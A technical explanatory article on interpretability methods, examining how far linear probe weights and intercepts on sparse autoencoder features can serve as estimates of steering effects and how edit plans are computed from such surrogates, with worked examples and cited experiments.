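# Linear probe weights as estimates of steering effects, and their limits for planning interventions

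## Background: features, steering and linear probes

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts some quantity from the internal activations of a neural network. Researchers mostly use probes to find out what information a language model carries at a given layer. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. A probe's weights seem to indicate how much the behaviour would change if someone altered one of the model's internal features, so people who steer models have a reason to treat the weights as easily obtained estimates of steering effects.

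### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a probability for every possible next token. It processes the tokens through a stack of layers. Between one layer and the next, each position has a vector of numbers, called the model's activations.

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the vector at each position is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that first represents the token) and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-2-7B,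 which appears often in this literature, has 4,096.

The additive structure makes steering easy to carry out. A vector that an experimenter adds to the stream enters it in the same way as a layer's output, and it persists unless a later layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single coordinate to stand for anything, and researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

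### Sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers treat as a unit they can measure and edit. Individual neurons make poor units because a single neuron is often active in unrelated contexts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises one hypothesis, that models represent more features than a layer has dimensions and so must use overlapping directions.

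A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that tries to undo this overlap. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector by a learned matrix, adds a bias, and sets most of the results to zero. What remains is a long list of non-negative numbers, the feature activations z_i, nearly all of them zero on any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the few that are not. For an activation vector h, the result is

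h = d_0 + z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_m·d_m + e

where d_0 is a constant offset, d_i is the decoder direction of feature i (the vector that the feature contributes per unit of its activation), and e is the error term, the part of h that the SAE fails to rebuild.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released SAEs for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. The models' residual streams have between 2,048 and 5,120 dimensions, while the SAEs have from about 32,000 to 128,000 features, and the encoder keeps only the 50 or 100 largest activations at each token. Training uses no labels, so the features have no names. The Qwen Team describe two ways to identify relevant features. One compares average activations on texts with and without a given property. The other gives another language model the texts on which a feature is most active and asks it for a description. Both methods rely on the text that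 activates a feature, and neither tests what happens when the feature is changed.

### Three ways to edit a feature

The simplest edit adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the residual stream:

h′ = h + t·d_i

Here t is the steering strength, which promotes the feature when positive and suppresses it when negative. In one of the Qwen Team's cases, a Qwen3 model was asked to continue a story in modern Chinese, and activating a feature associated with classical Chinese shifted the continuation to a classical literary style. In another, a model mixed stray Chinese text into its answer to an English prompt, and suppressing a Chinese-language feature removed the Chinese text.

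A second kind of edit, often called clamping, fixes the feature at a chosen value c, whatever its activation would otherwise have been:

h′ = h + (c − z_i)·d_i

The best-known case is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a demonstration in which amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet's replies focus on the bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) presented the underlying research in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. A forum post titled *Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, which quotes the paper, gives the setting as ten times the feature's maximum activation, at which point the model started to identify itself as the bridge. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that the same constant c can have very different effects on different tokens and prompts, so they instead set the edited feature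 to a multiple of the largest feature activation present.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution. Zero-ablation takes the whole of it away, and mean-ablation replaces the activation with a reference mean r:

h′ = h − z_i·d_i  (zero-ablation)

h′ = h + (r − z_i)·d_i  (mean-ablation)

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Google's Gemma-2-9B the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zero-ablating the feature that their discovery method ranked 23rd for the task, at every position but the first, raised this to 0.403. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, although that edit was four times larger. They picked the example by a rule written after the main analysis, so it illustrates the phenomenon but is weak evidence of how common it is.

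These edits all move the activation along the same line, but by different amounts. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 on some token. Steering with t = 5 adds five units of d_i, clamping at 5 adds two, and zero-ablation subtracts three. On a token where the feature is inactive, steering and clamping both add five units, while zero-ablation does nothing. The size of an ablation therefore varies across prompts, and on many prompts it is zero.

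The formulas above keep the error term e, as Guo and colleagues do. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, follow another common practice. They change the feature's activation, run the decoder, and replace the original vector with the decoder's output, which discards e. This changes the model's activations even when the edit is zero, so a measured effect combines the feature's influence with the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error.

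### Linear probes and log-odds

In its plainest form a probe predicts a number. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, define a regression probe as a linear map from activations to a continuous target: multiply each activation by a weight, add up the products, and add an intercept, with weights and intercept that minimise the squared error over a set of examples. For a yes-or-no target the usual choice is logistic regression, which predicts a probability:

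p = sigmoid(w·z + b)

Here z is the list of feature activations, w is the list of weights, one per feature, w·z is the sum of each weight times its feature's activation, and b is the intercept. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is the base of natural logarithms, turns any number into a number between 0 and 1.

The number inside the sigmoid is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities give negative log-odds. The probe is linear in the log-odds, not in p.

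Fitting a probe does not change the language model. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a typical set-up in which the prompt is a question about whether one thing causes another. A logistic probe predicts the answer from the activations at a chosen layer, and the model gives its own Yes or No in the same run. The probe and the model can disagree. According to the paper, models can encode the direction of causation while their Yes/No answers fail to express it.

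Linear probes can be trained on raw activations or on SAE features. A probe on raw activations has a weight vector that is itself a direction in the residual stream, so an experimenter can steer with it directly, as Bhalla and colleagues do when they add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activation. A probe on SAE features has one weight for each feature, and the edit goes along that feature's decoder direction. A surrogate for planning edits is usually a probe on SAE features that stands in for everything the model computes between those features and its behaviour. Much of the experimental evidence comes from probes on raw activations, but it is relevant to surrogates because both approaches use weights from a prediction problem to estimate the result of an edit.

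### Behaviour scores

Measuring how much an edit changes a model's behaviour requires a numerical score for that behaviour. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent true and false statements. Their prompts end in "This statement is:", and one of their scores is the log-probability of "TRUE" minus the log-probability of "FALSE". This equals the difference between the two tokens' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, because the conversion divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels in the subtraction. A score of 1.39 means that "TRUE" is four times as likely as "FALSE". If those two are the only answers that count, the score is the log-odds of "TRUE", which puts it in the same units as a logistic probe's w·z + b.

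Other tasks require different scores. Guo and colleagues use the log-probability of the correct answer, rescaled within each task. Emneby and colleagues have Llama-2-7B complete "was born in 19" after a person's name. They average the ten possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities, to get an expected decade between 0 and 9. For open-ended text, Arad and colleagues count the output tokens related to a concept.

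A probe's target can be a score of this kind or a fact about the world. Guo and colleagues fit their probes to the model's own output, while Emneby and colleagues fit theirs to the person's true birth year, and Marks and Tegmark to whether the statement is true. A probe for a fact can be very accurate even when the model gives a different answer, which puts it at a disadvantage for predicting behaviour compared with a probe fit to the model's output.

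### Prediction and control

Even a probe with the right target describes only unedited runs. Its weights summarise how features and scores vary together across a set of prompts. A planner, someone who chooses which features to change and by how much, needs to know how changing one feature affects the score when the prompt stays the same. Guo and colleagues write that "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional". Emneby and colleagues make the same point about single variables, which a probe may decode well from a direction that the network never uses. Bhalla and colleagues call this mismatch the "predict/control discrepancy", a term from earlier work by Wattenberg and Viégas.

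Arad and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 2 with two features. The first activates very reliably on the word "primary". With moderate steering the model wrote ordinary sentences, and with strong steering it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The second feature, in a later layer, promotes words for hair, although those words are not what activates it. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Features that both detect a concept reliably and steer the output well were rare in the two Gemma 2 models they examined.

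The same thing can happen with two probes for one concept. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to statements about cities and their negations, then used each probe's direction to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The two types of probe were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements, but the direction from logistic regression scored 0.33, while the direction from the mean of the false examples to the mean of the true ones scored 0.85. *MURANO* (2026), a toolkit for reproducing such experiments, obtained 0.88 for the second direction.

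Signs need checking as well as sizes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a bug in its own steering code, which treated every SAE feature as pointing the same way as the true feature it matched. In one test model the SAE feature pointed the opposite way, so the code pushed in the wrong direction and the measured effect was exactly zero.

A probe's weights may still be useful for control, but how accurate they have to be depends on their use. Errors that are acceptable when shortlisting features to test would be too large when calculating how much to change each one. *ObserverBench* (2026) builds its benchmark around this idea and tests whether an estimate of a mechanism supports a particular intervention specified in advance.

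### Why use a surrogate at all

One could instead steer with every feature and record what happens, but this would require generating a very large number of texts. Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts to evaluate each feature, and tested 100 randomly chosen features per layer. Their SAEs have about 16,000 features each, so covering every feature in one layer would take about 800,000 texts at a single steering strength, or about four million at five strengths. One of the widest *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries, with 128,000 features, would require 6.4 million texts per strength for a single layer, and the models have 40 or more layers.

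Fitting a probe requires running each prompt through the unedited model once. Guo and colleagues had 7,063 prompts for selecting features across eleven tasks, under one per cent of the 800,000 texts above. One regression then gives a weight to every feature in the fit, and a larger dictionary requires no further runs of the model. Researchers hope to avoid interventions with other methods too. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tests whether easily computed statistics, such as how often features are active together, can predict how stable a feature's steering effect will be and how far its side effects will spread.

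Some alternatives to the probe need less computing than full steering tests. Arad and colleagues also have a quick score that takes one run of the model per feature, or about 16,000 runs for a dictionary of that size. Gradients need even less. One backward pass per prompt (the computation that training uses to find how the output responds to small changes inside the network) gives the slope of the score in every direction at once, and multiplying that slope by each d_i yields an estimate for every feature in the dictionary. The probe saves rather little computing compared with gradients, but once someone has stored the activations and scores, fitting it requires no further access to the model.

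## How weights and the intercept are read as sensitivities

A logistic probe on SAE features computes the log-odds as w·z + b. If z_i rises by one unit and every other feature stays the same, the log-odds change by w_i, which is called the surrogate sensitivity of feature i. Within the surrogate, this sensitivity is exact for any starting point and any size of change. Steering feature i by t units changes the surrogate's log-odds by t·w_i, and zero-ablating it changes them by −w_i·z_i. With a weight of 0.5, each extra unit multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

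A one-unit increase in z_i always adds w_i to the surrogate's log-odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability p. The slope of the sigmoid at p is p(1 − p), so a small change in z_i changes the probability by w_i·p(1 − p) per unit. With w_i = 0.5, this rate is 0.125 at p = 0.5, 0.045 at p = 0.9 and 0.005 at p = 0.99. A whole unit is too large a change for the rate to be accurate, since a one-unit increase from p = 0.9 takes the probability to 0.937 rather than the predicted 0.945. A sensitivity in probability units therefore depends on the prompt, and an average over prompts mostly reflects those where the surrogate's probability was near 0.5.

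The causal sensitivity s_i is how much the model's actual output changes per unit of edit to feature i. This algebra does not imply that s_i equals w_i.

### Units change the ranking

A weight is a rate per unit of activation, and SAE activations have no natural unit. Doubling a decoder direction d_i and halving its activation z_i leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged but doubles the probe's weight for that feature. Guo and colleagues remove this ambiguity by scaling every decoder direction to length one and multiplying each activation by the direction's original length. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a median decoder length of 0.9996 in an SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, so they made no correction.

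Even with the lengths settled, features differ in how strongly and how often they activate. The table below uses invented numbers for three features. "Mean" is the average activation over all prompts, including those where the feature is zero.

| Feature | Weight w | Decoder length | Standard deviation | Mean | w per unit of length | w per standard deviation | w × mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
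| A | 1.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Ranking the features by raw weight gives the order A, B, C. Dividing the weights by decoder length gives B, A, C; scaling them by standard deviation gives B, C, A; and multiplying them by mean activation gives C, B, A. Each ranking corresponds to a different edit, so none is correct in general. Dividing by decoder length suits edits that add vectors of equal length to the residual stream. Multiplying by the activation suits zero-ablation, since that is the amount the edit removes. Scaling by standard deviation suits edits meant to keep each feature within its normal range.

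Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment shows how much the choice between raw weights and weights multiplied by activation differences can matter. They fitted a sparse logistic probe to GPT-2 Small's SAE features to separate positive from negative film reviews. Then they steered 116 features one at a time at the last token and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects, but the size of a weight was a poor predictor of the size of an effect (0.10, not significant). When they multiplied each weight by the difference between the feature's activation and a baseline, the correlation with effect size rose to 0.26 and the correlation with signed effects fell to −0.05.

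Two aspects of the design probably contributed. The steering step was larger for features with larger typical activations, which favours any score that includes the activation when the test is about size. And if the baseline is itself an average over similar reviews, the mean of activation minus baseline is close to zero, so its sign may be mostly sampling noise. Even so, these figures suggest that the same fitted weights can look informative about direction or about magnitude, depending on what one multiplies them by.

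A correlation is a weight in another unit. The least-squares weight of a probe that uses a single feature equals the feature's correlation with the target, multiplied by the target's standard deviation and divided by the feature's. Guo and colleagues point out that a difference between class means converts to a weight in the same way. Ranking features by correlation is therefore the same as ranking them by their one-feature probe weights, measured per standard deviation of each feature. But these weights don't hold the other features fixed, because each probe ignores them.

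### The intercept and the distance to a target

The weights give a rate of change. To know how much change is necessary, a planner also needs the starting point, which depends on b. Suppose that w·z = 1.2 on some prompt and b = −2.0. The log-odds are −0.8 and the probability is 0.31. Reaching the threshold of 0.5 requires another 0.8, and a feature with a weight of 0.4 would have to rise by two units. For a target log-odds L*, the general formula for a single feature is

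t = (L* − w·z − b) / w_i

With several features there are many ways to cover the same distance, and choosing among them is an optimisation problem.

An error in b doesn't affect the ranking of features, but it changes every computed dose. One common source of error is the class balance of the training data. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds of y = 1 given z = ln[P(z | y = 1) / P(z | y = 0)] + ln[π / (1 − π)]

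where π is the share of positive examples. If the first term is linear in z, the weights and part of the intercept come from it. The second term is a constant, so it goes entirely into b. Now suppose that the training set was half positive, while positives make up one in ten of the prompts on which the planner will use the probe. If the texts within each class are otherwise alike, the correct intercept is lower by ln 9, about 2.2. The log-odds in the example drop from −0.8 to −3.0, and the edit that reaches the threshold grows from 2 units to 7.5.

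Balanced training sets are popular because they make accuracy easy to interpret, so this situation is not unusual. AUROC, the usual quality score, doesn't reveal an incorrect intercept either. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen negative one. Adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, so a probe can have an AUROC of 0.98 and an intercept that is wrong by any amount.

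The intercept b is the probe's log-odds for a prompt on which no feature is active. Such a prompt may not exist, because some encoders, including those of *Qwen-Scope*, keep a fixed number of features at every token. The intercept also absorbs the contribution of features that hardly vary in the training data. If a feature equals 4 on every training prompt and has a weight of 0.2, it adds a constant 0.8 to the log-odds. A probe with a weight of zero and an intercept 0.8 higher would fit the training data equally well. The two probes make the same predictions for every unedited prompt, but only the first predicts that ablating the feature will lower the log-odds.

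### Fitted and projected weights

There are two ways to get one number per SAE feature. The examples so far use a probe fitted directly to the activations z. The alternative is to fit a probe to the dense activation h, the vector in the residual stream, and then project its weight vector onto each decoder direction:

c_i = w·d_i

Here w has as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions. Substituting the SAE's decomposition of h into the dense probe gives

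w·h + b = (b + w·d_0) + c_1·z_1 + … + c_m·z_m + w·e

The c_i serve as the weights, and the intercept includes the contribution of the SAE's constant offset. A term w·e remains because the probe may depend on e, the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Adding one unit of d_i to the residual stream changes the dense probe's output by exactly c_i, even if feature i was never active in the training data. The data doesn't constrain such a feature's weight in a probe fitted on feature activations, so any penalty on the weights will set it to zero. Suppose features 1 and 2 have unit-length decoder directions with dot product 0.9, and the dense probe's weight vector is 2·d_1. Then c_1 = 2 and c_2 = 1.8, whether or not feature 2 is ever active. If the later layers respond to the direction and not to the feature label, the projected value is the better guess, since pushing along d_2 is mostly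 pushing along d_1.

Projection has the weakness of ignoring activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) projected a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct onto an SAE with 16,384 features. They prompted the model to answer deceptively when judging statements as true or false. Ablating the 16 features with the largest |c_i| changed the answer on 6.1 per cent of the statements. They also selected 16 features with a learned mask, which favours features whose c_i multiplied by activation contributes most to reproducing the probe's output. Ablating those changed 17.6 per cent of the answers, while ablating random features changed 0.8 per cent. Only three features were in both sets of 16.

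This is the units problem again. An ablation removes z_i·d_i, so a score without z_i omits one of the two factors. That explains only part of the result, because the 16 most aligned features were active enough that ablating them removed 13.9 per cent of the residual stream's length on average. The result also comes from one model at one layer, and the SAE's reconstruction missed about a fifth of the activation (a normalised squared error of 0.21), so the c_i don't capture everything the probe depends on.

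### Labels, model outputs and the model's own last layer

How well a weight estimates a steering effect depends on what the probe predicts. When the labels are facts about the world, the weight has the wrong units. For example, the weight of a truth probe is a change in the log-odds that a statement is true, but editing a language model does not change whether the statement is true. Interpreting the weight as a behavioural sensitivity requires assuming that the model's answer follows the label.

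In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, a probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model, under instructions to deceive, answered correctly only 40 per cent of the time. In a sample of 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times. A truth probe's intercept reflects the share of true statements in its training set and cannot represent a strong tendency to answer "True". The distance to the threshold computed from such a probe is therefore not the distance to the point where the model's answer changes.

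Labels from the model's own outputs set the probe's units. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume in their theory that the probe's target is the output the intervention is meant to change, up to rescaling and random noise. The probe-implied change and the measured effect are then two estimates of the same quantity, so the difference between them is an error, though it can still be large.

The last layer of an image classifier is usually a linear map whose weights are part of the model, so there is no need to fit a surrogate. The logit of each class is a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, so adding t·d_i to the activations changes the logit of class k by exactly t·(w_k·d_i) for any t. The projected weight w_k·d_i is therefore the causal sensitivity of the logit. A change in the predicted class depends on the difference between two logits, so the relevant sensitivity is (w_k − w_j)·d_i,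 where j is the competing class. Language models are similar, but they normalise the residual stream before the final matrix, which makes the last step slightly nonlinear.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, uses this setting to calculate how much suppression a class can withstand. He trained SAEs on the activations just before the last layer of two image classifiers, ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. To suppress a feature he edits the layer's weights instead of the activations. Each weight w_j of the class in question becomes w_j·max(0, 1 − a·|d_j|), where d_j is the j-th entry of the feature's decoder direction and a is the strength of suppression. While no factor has reached zero, the logit without its bias is Z − a·R, with

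Z = sum of w_j·x_j,  R = sum of |d_j|·w_j·x_j

and x_j the activations. The critical strength, at which this quantity reaches zero, is Z/R: a distance divided by a sensitivity, as in the formula for t above.

For ResNet-18, the estimate worked reasonably well as a lower bound. It was close to both the numerical solution and the strength at which accuracy on the class fell to one half. For ViT-B/16, it was much too low. Flovik relates the poorer results to the curved representations of vision transformers and to their less confident logits. The immediate cause of the low estimate is the max(0, …), the only difference between the analytical and numerical versions. Most images in the transformer needed suppression so strong that some factors had already reached zero, and their contributions couldn't fall any further. The linear formula therefore fails once the edit stops being linear, even though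 it uses the model's real weights.

The formula also leaves out the class bias and the competing classes, so it marks where the evidence for a class is gone rather than where the prediction changes. In the vision transformer, predictions changed well before the evidence was gone. A feature for towers shows why the margin between classes matters. It was active on images of both churches and petrol pumps, but suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps and had little effect on churches. Flovik attributes the difference to churches having other identifying features, such as stained glass and steeples.

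### A weight is a filter

Outside the final layer, where the weights come from a fit, there is a further difficulty that neither better units nor better labels will remove. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described it for brain recordings. Suppose that one channel contains a signal plus noise and another contains only the noise:

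x_1 = signal + noise
x_2 = noise

The best linear estimate of the signal is x_1 − x_2, with weights (1, −1). The second channel carries no signal, but its weight is as large as the first channel's because subtracting it cancels the noise.

An irrelevant channel can also get a positive weight, so the sign does not reliably identify it. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging paper, gives a version of the example in which x_1 is the target minus the noise, so both weights are +1. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes differ only in their average on x_1, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the irrelevant channel, x_2, gets the larger weight. On its own, x_1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label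 and x_2 has one of 0.04, while the weighted combination reaches 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter. A filter specifies how to combine measurements in order to extract a quantity, and it has to suppress noise as well as pick up the signal. The activation pattern describes how the measurements vary along with the extracted quantity. For a single probe it is

activation pattern = Σ·w / Var(w·x)

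where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements. In the first example, if signal and noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, then Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0). The pattern correctly shows the signal in x_1 only. Filter and pattern are proportional for every choice of weights only if the measurements are uncorrelated and have equal variances. SAE features seldom meet that condition, since a concept is often spread over several features that are active together.

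Suppose that feature 1 is active on refusals and on legal language, and feature 2 is active on legal language only. A probe for refusals will give feature 2 a negative weight. Someone who reads that weight as a sensitivity and wants fewer refusals would amplify feature 2. Whether this works depends on how the later layers use feature 2, which neither the filter nor the pattern shows. If those layers also subtract feature 2 from feature 1, the weight of −1 is correct and the pattern's zero is wrong, but if they ignore feature 2, the edit does nothing. Guo and colleagues give a simpler example, in which two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate has a weight of 1, but editing that coordinate has no effect.

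The activation pattern corrects a mistake about where a signal is present, which was the question in brain imaging, but it does not measure the effect of editing one feature. It is more useful when the edit moves the whole activation vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that for the linear discriminant, which is the best probe when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the activation pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means. They built a series of directions ranging from a close variant of that discriminant to the mean difference, and steered three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with each one. To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

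In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had 21 per cent of the mean difference's effect in Llama, 25 per cent in Qwen and 64 per cent in Gemma. For sentiment, it had 76 to 100 per cent of the effect. An intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27 to 56 per cent for sentiment, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and the steering tests used the same texts. The mean difference is therefore a good default for whole-vector steering, but not optimal. Sadeghi and Becker did not test SAE features, where a planner changes one coordinate without changing the others that usually vary with it.

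### Sparse weights as a list of features that matter

One recipe from December 2025 takes fitted weights at face value. It starts from 64 pairs of sentences, one in each pair about AI or computers and the other about people doing comparable things. It fits a sparse linear probe to the SAE activations of Gemma 2 2B, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and treats the 82 remaining weights as a direct account of which features matter and by how much. The steering vector is the sum of the corresponding decoder directions, each multiplied by its weight:

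v = w_1·d_1 + w_2·d_2 + … + w_82·d_82

A list of 82 labelled features is much easier to inspect than a vector of a few thousand unlabelled numbers, and anyone can delete an entry that looks wrong and rebuild the vector in seconds. The probe classified 88.5 per cent of the validation sentences correctly. With the vector subtracted at a strength of 2,000, the model described itself as a woman of the sea and the moon when asked what it was, but it still answered yes when asked whether it was an AI.

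The recipe's interpretation of the weights is correct only if three assumptions hold. First, the topic of a human-written sentence has to stand in for the model's behaviour when it talks about itself. Second, one unit of activation has to be comparable across features, because v changes each feature in proportion to its raw weight. Third, a large weight has to mark a feature that produces the concept, though it could equally mark one that cancels noise. For example, a feature for fortune cookies and superstition received a negative weight. That weight could reflect the model treating superstition as the opposite of computing, chance in a sample of 64 sentence pairs, or a correction for another feature that is active on both kinds of text. The weights alone can't distinguish these explanations. Neither can the steering test, because it changed all 82 features at once, used a strength that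 did not come from the probe, and included no random vector of the same length for comparison. Sparsity shortens the list of features, but which ones remain can depend heavily on the penalty.

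## How an edit plan is computed from a surrogate

An edit plan specifies which features to change, in which direction and by how much. The strength formula for a single feature extends to any direction in the residual stream and to several features at once.

### The strength along one direction

Let h be the activation on a given prompt and v the direction of the edit. Adding t·v changes the probe's log-odds from w·h + b to w·h + b + t·(w·v). If p* is the target probability and logit(p*) its log-odds, then setting the new log-odds equal to logit(p*) and solving for t gives

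t = (logit(p*) − w·h − b) / (w·v)

The numerator is the gap to the target and the denominator is the gain per unit of strength. When a planner uses a probe fitted to raw activations to steer an SAE feature, v is d_i and the denominator is the projected weight c_i. Ranking features by the size of c_i, as Tiwari and colleagues do, therefore puts first the feature that would need the weakest edit if it were the only one edited.

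Usually v is the probe's own weight vector w, scaled to length one, which makes the denominator the length of w. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this v in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*. They compute t separately for each prompt, so a very toxic prompt gets a larger edit than a mildly toxic one, and they make no edit if the prompt already meets the target.

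A unit vector at angle θ to w gains only cos θ times as much, so at 60 degrees it needs twice the strength. By this calculation w is always the most efficient direction, but this result is purely algebraic, and in Sadeghi and Becker's tests the mean difference often steered better. For a direction at right angles to w, the formula gives no finite strength, even if that direction steers the model well.

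Zhang and colleagues fitted their probes to small sets of contrasting prompts, about 100 pairs per concept. One version took its labels from the prompts, and the other kept only prompts whose responses showed or lacked the concept as intended, which ties the label more closely to behaviour. They had Llama-2-7B-chat continue 1,000 very toxic prompts and scored the continuations with an external toxicity classifier. The average score fell from 0.181 to 0.123 with prompt labels and to 0.088 with response labels. Prompt labels did better in the base Llama-2-7B, which has no chat training. There the score fell from 0.415 to 0.349 with prompt labels and to 0.396 with response labels.

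These scores are based on the model's output, so they are evidence that the procedure steers. They are weaker evidence for the formula, because the fixed-strength method it was compared with, which reached 0.162 on the chat model, also used a different direction. The comparison can't separate the benefit of a better direction from the benefit of a better strength.

### Two features and many plans

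With more than one feature, many edits close the same gap. Take an invented example with two SAE features, intercept b = −2, weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and current activations z = (0.4, 0.6). The score is

−2 + 1.5·0.4 + 0.5·0.6 = −1.1

which corresponds to a probability of 0.25. A target of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, so the plan has to gain 3.30. Writing Δ_1 and Δ_2 for the changes in the two activations, the only requirement is

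1.5·Δ_1 + 0.5·Δ_2 = 3.30

Every point on this line reaches the target, and the surrogate does not rank them. The planner has to add a penalty to choose among them, and the plan depends on which penalty it uses.

One common cost is the Euclidean length of the edit, the square root of the sum of squared changes. For a given length, the gain w·Δ is largest when Δ points along w, so the shortest edit that gains g is

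Δ = g·w / (w·w)

In the example, w·w = 2.5 and the plan is (1.98, 0.66). Each feature changes in proportion to its weight, as in the December 2025 recipe.

The size of an edit can also be measured by the total absolute change, |Δ_1| + |Δ_2|. Each unit of change in feature i produces a gain of |w_i|, so the smallest edit changes only the feature with the largest |w_i|. In this example, it raises feature 1 by 3.30/1.5 = 2.20 and leaves feature 2 unchanged.

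Both measures of edit size treat a unit of one feature as equivalent to a unit of another. If the planner measures each change in standard deviations of that feature, the shortest edit changes feature i in proportion to w_i·σ_i², where σ_i is the standard deviation. For example, if feature 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 and feature 2 has one of 2, the plan becomes (0.79, 4.22), and most of the change is now in feature 2, which has the smaller weight. The table compares these plans and one with an upper limit on feature 1.

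| Plan | Change in feature 1 | Change in feature 2 | Euclidean length | Total absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest edit | 1.98 | 0.66 | 2.09 | 2.64 |
| Smallest total change | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Shortest in standard deviations | 0.79 | 4.22 | 4.29 | 5.01 |
| Shortest with feature 1 at most 2.0 | 1.60 | 1.79 | 2.40 | 3.39 |

The surrogate predicts a probability of exactly 0.9 for all four. An experiment is needed to find out whether the model's real output changes equally under all four.

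An edit's length in feature activations also differs from its length in the residual stream, where the edit is made. If the two decoder directions have length one and a dot product of 0.5, raising both features adds their shared component twice. The shortest edit in the residual stream is then (2.36, −0.47). It lowers feature 2, despite that feature's positive weight, because this cancels part of the vector that feature 1 adds. This result follows from treating the two activations as separate inputs to the surrogate. If the later layers respond only to the total vector, the cancellation may also remove some of the intended effect.

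### Limits on the activations

Because SAE activations are never negative, a plan can lower feature i by at most z_i. This limit can put a suppression target out of reach. Suppose the target in the example is a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. The log-odds would have to fall from −1.1 to −2.20, but zero-ablating both features lowers them only to the intercept of −2, a probability of 0.12. In a larger dictionary, the planner could lower them further by raising features with negative weights, but the concern about noise-cancelling weights is most serious for those features.

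An experimenter can subtract more than z_i·d_i from the residual stream, but the encoder would never assign the planned value to the resulting activation, so the surrogate has no data on what happens there.

The same reasoning supports an upper limit. The shortest edit raises feature 1 from 0.4 to 2.38. If feature 1 never exceeded 2.0 in the data, it can rise by only 1.6, which gains 2.40, and feature 2 has to rise by 1.79 to make up the rest. In general, the planner can fix each feature that hits its limit and close the remaining gap by changing the others in proportion to their weights. If the planner minimizes the total absolute change instead, it changes the feature with the largest weight first, up to its limit, then the next. With two features, both methods give the same edit once feature 1 is at its limit.

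Tight limits can also make a target unreachable. With upper limits of 1.5 and 2.0, changing the two features can raise the surrogate's score by at most 1.1·1.5 + 1.4·0.5 = 2.35, so its probability cannot exceed 0.78. This is useful for a planner to know, since a formula that ignored the limits would have returned a plan anyway.

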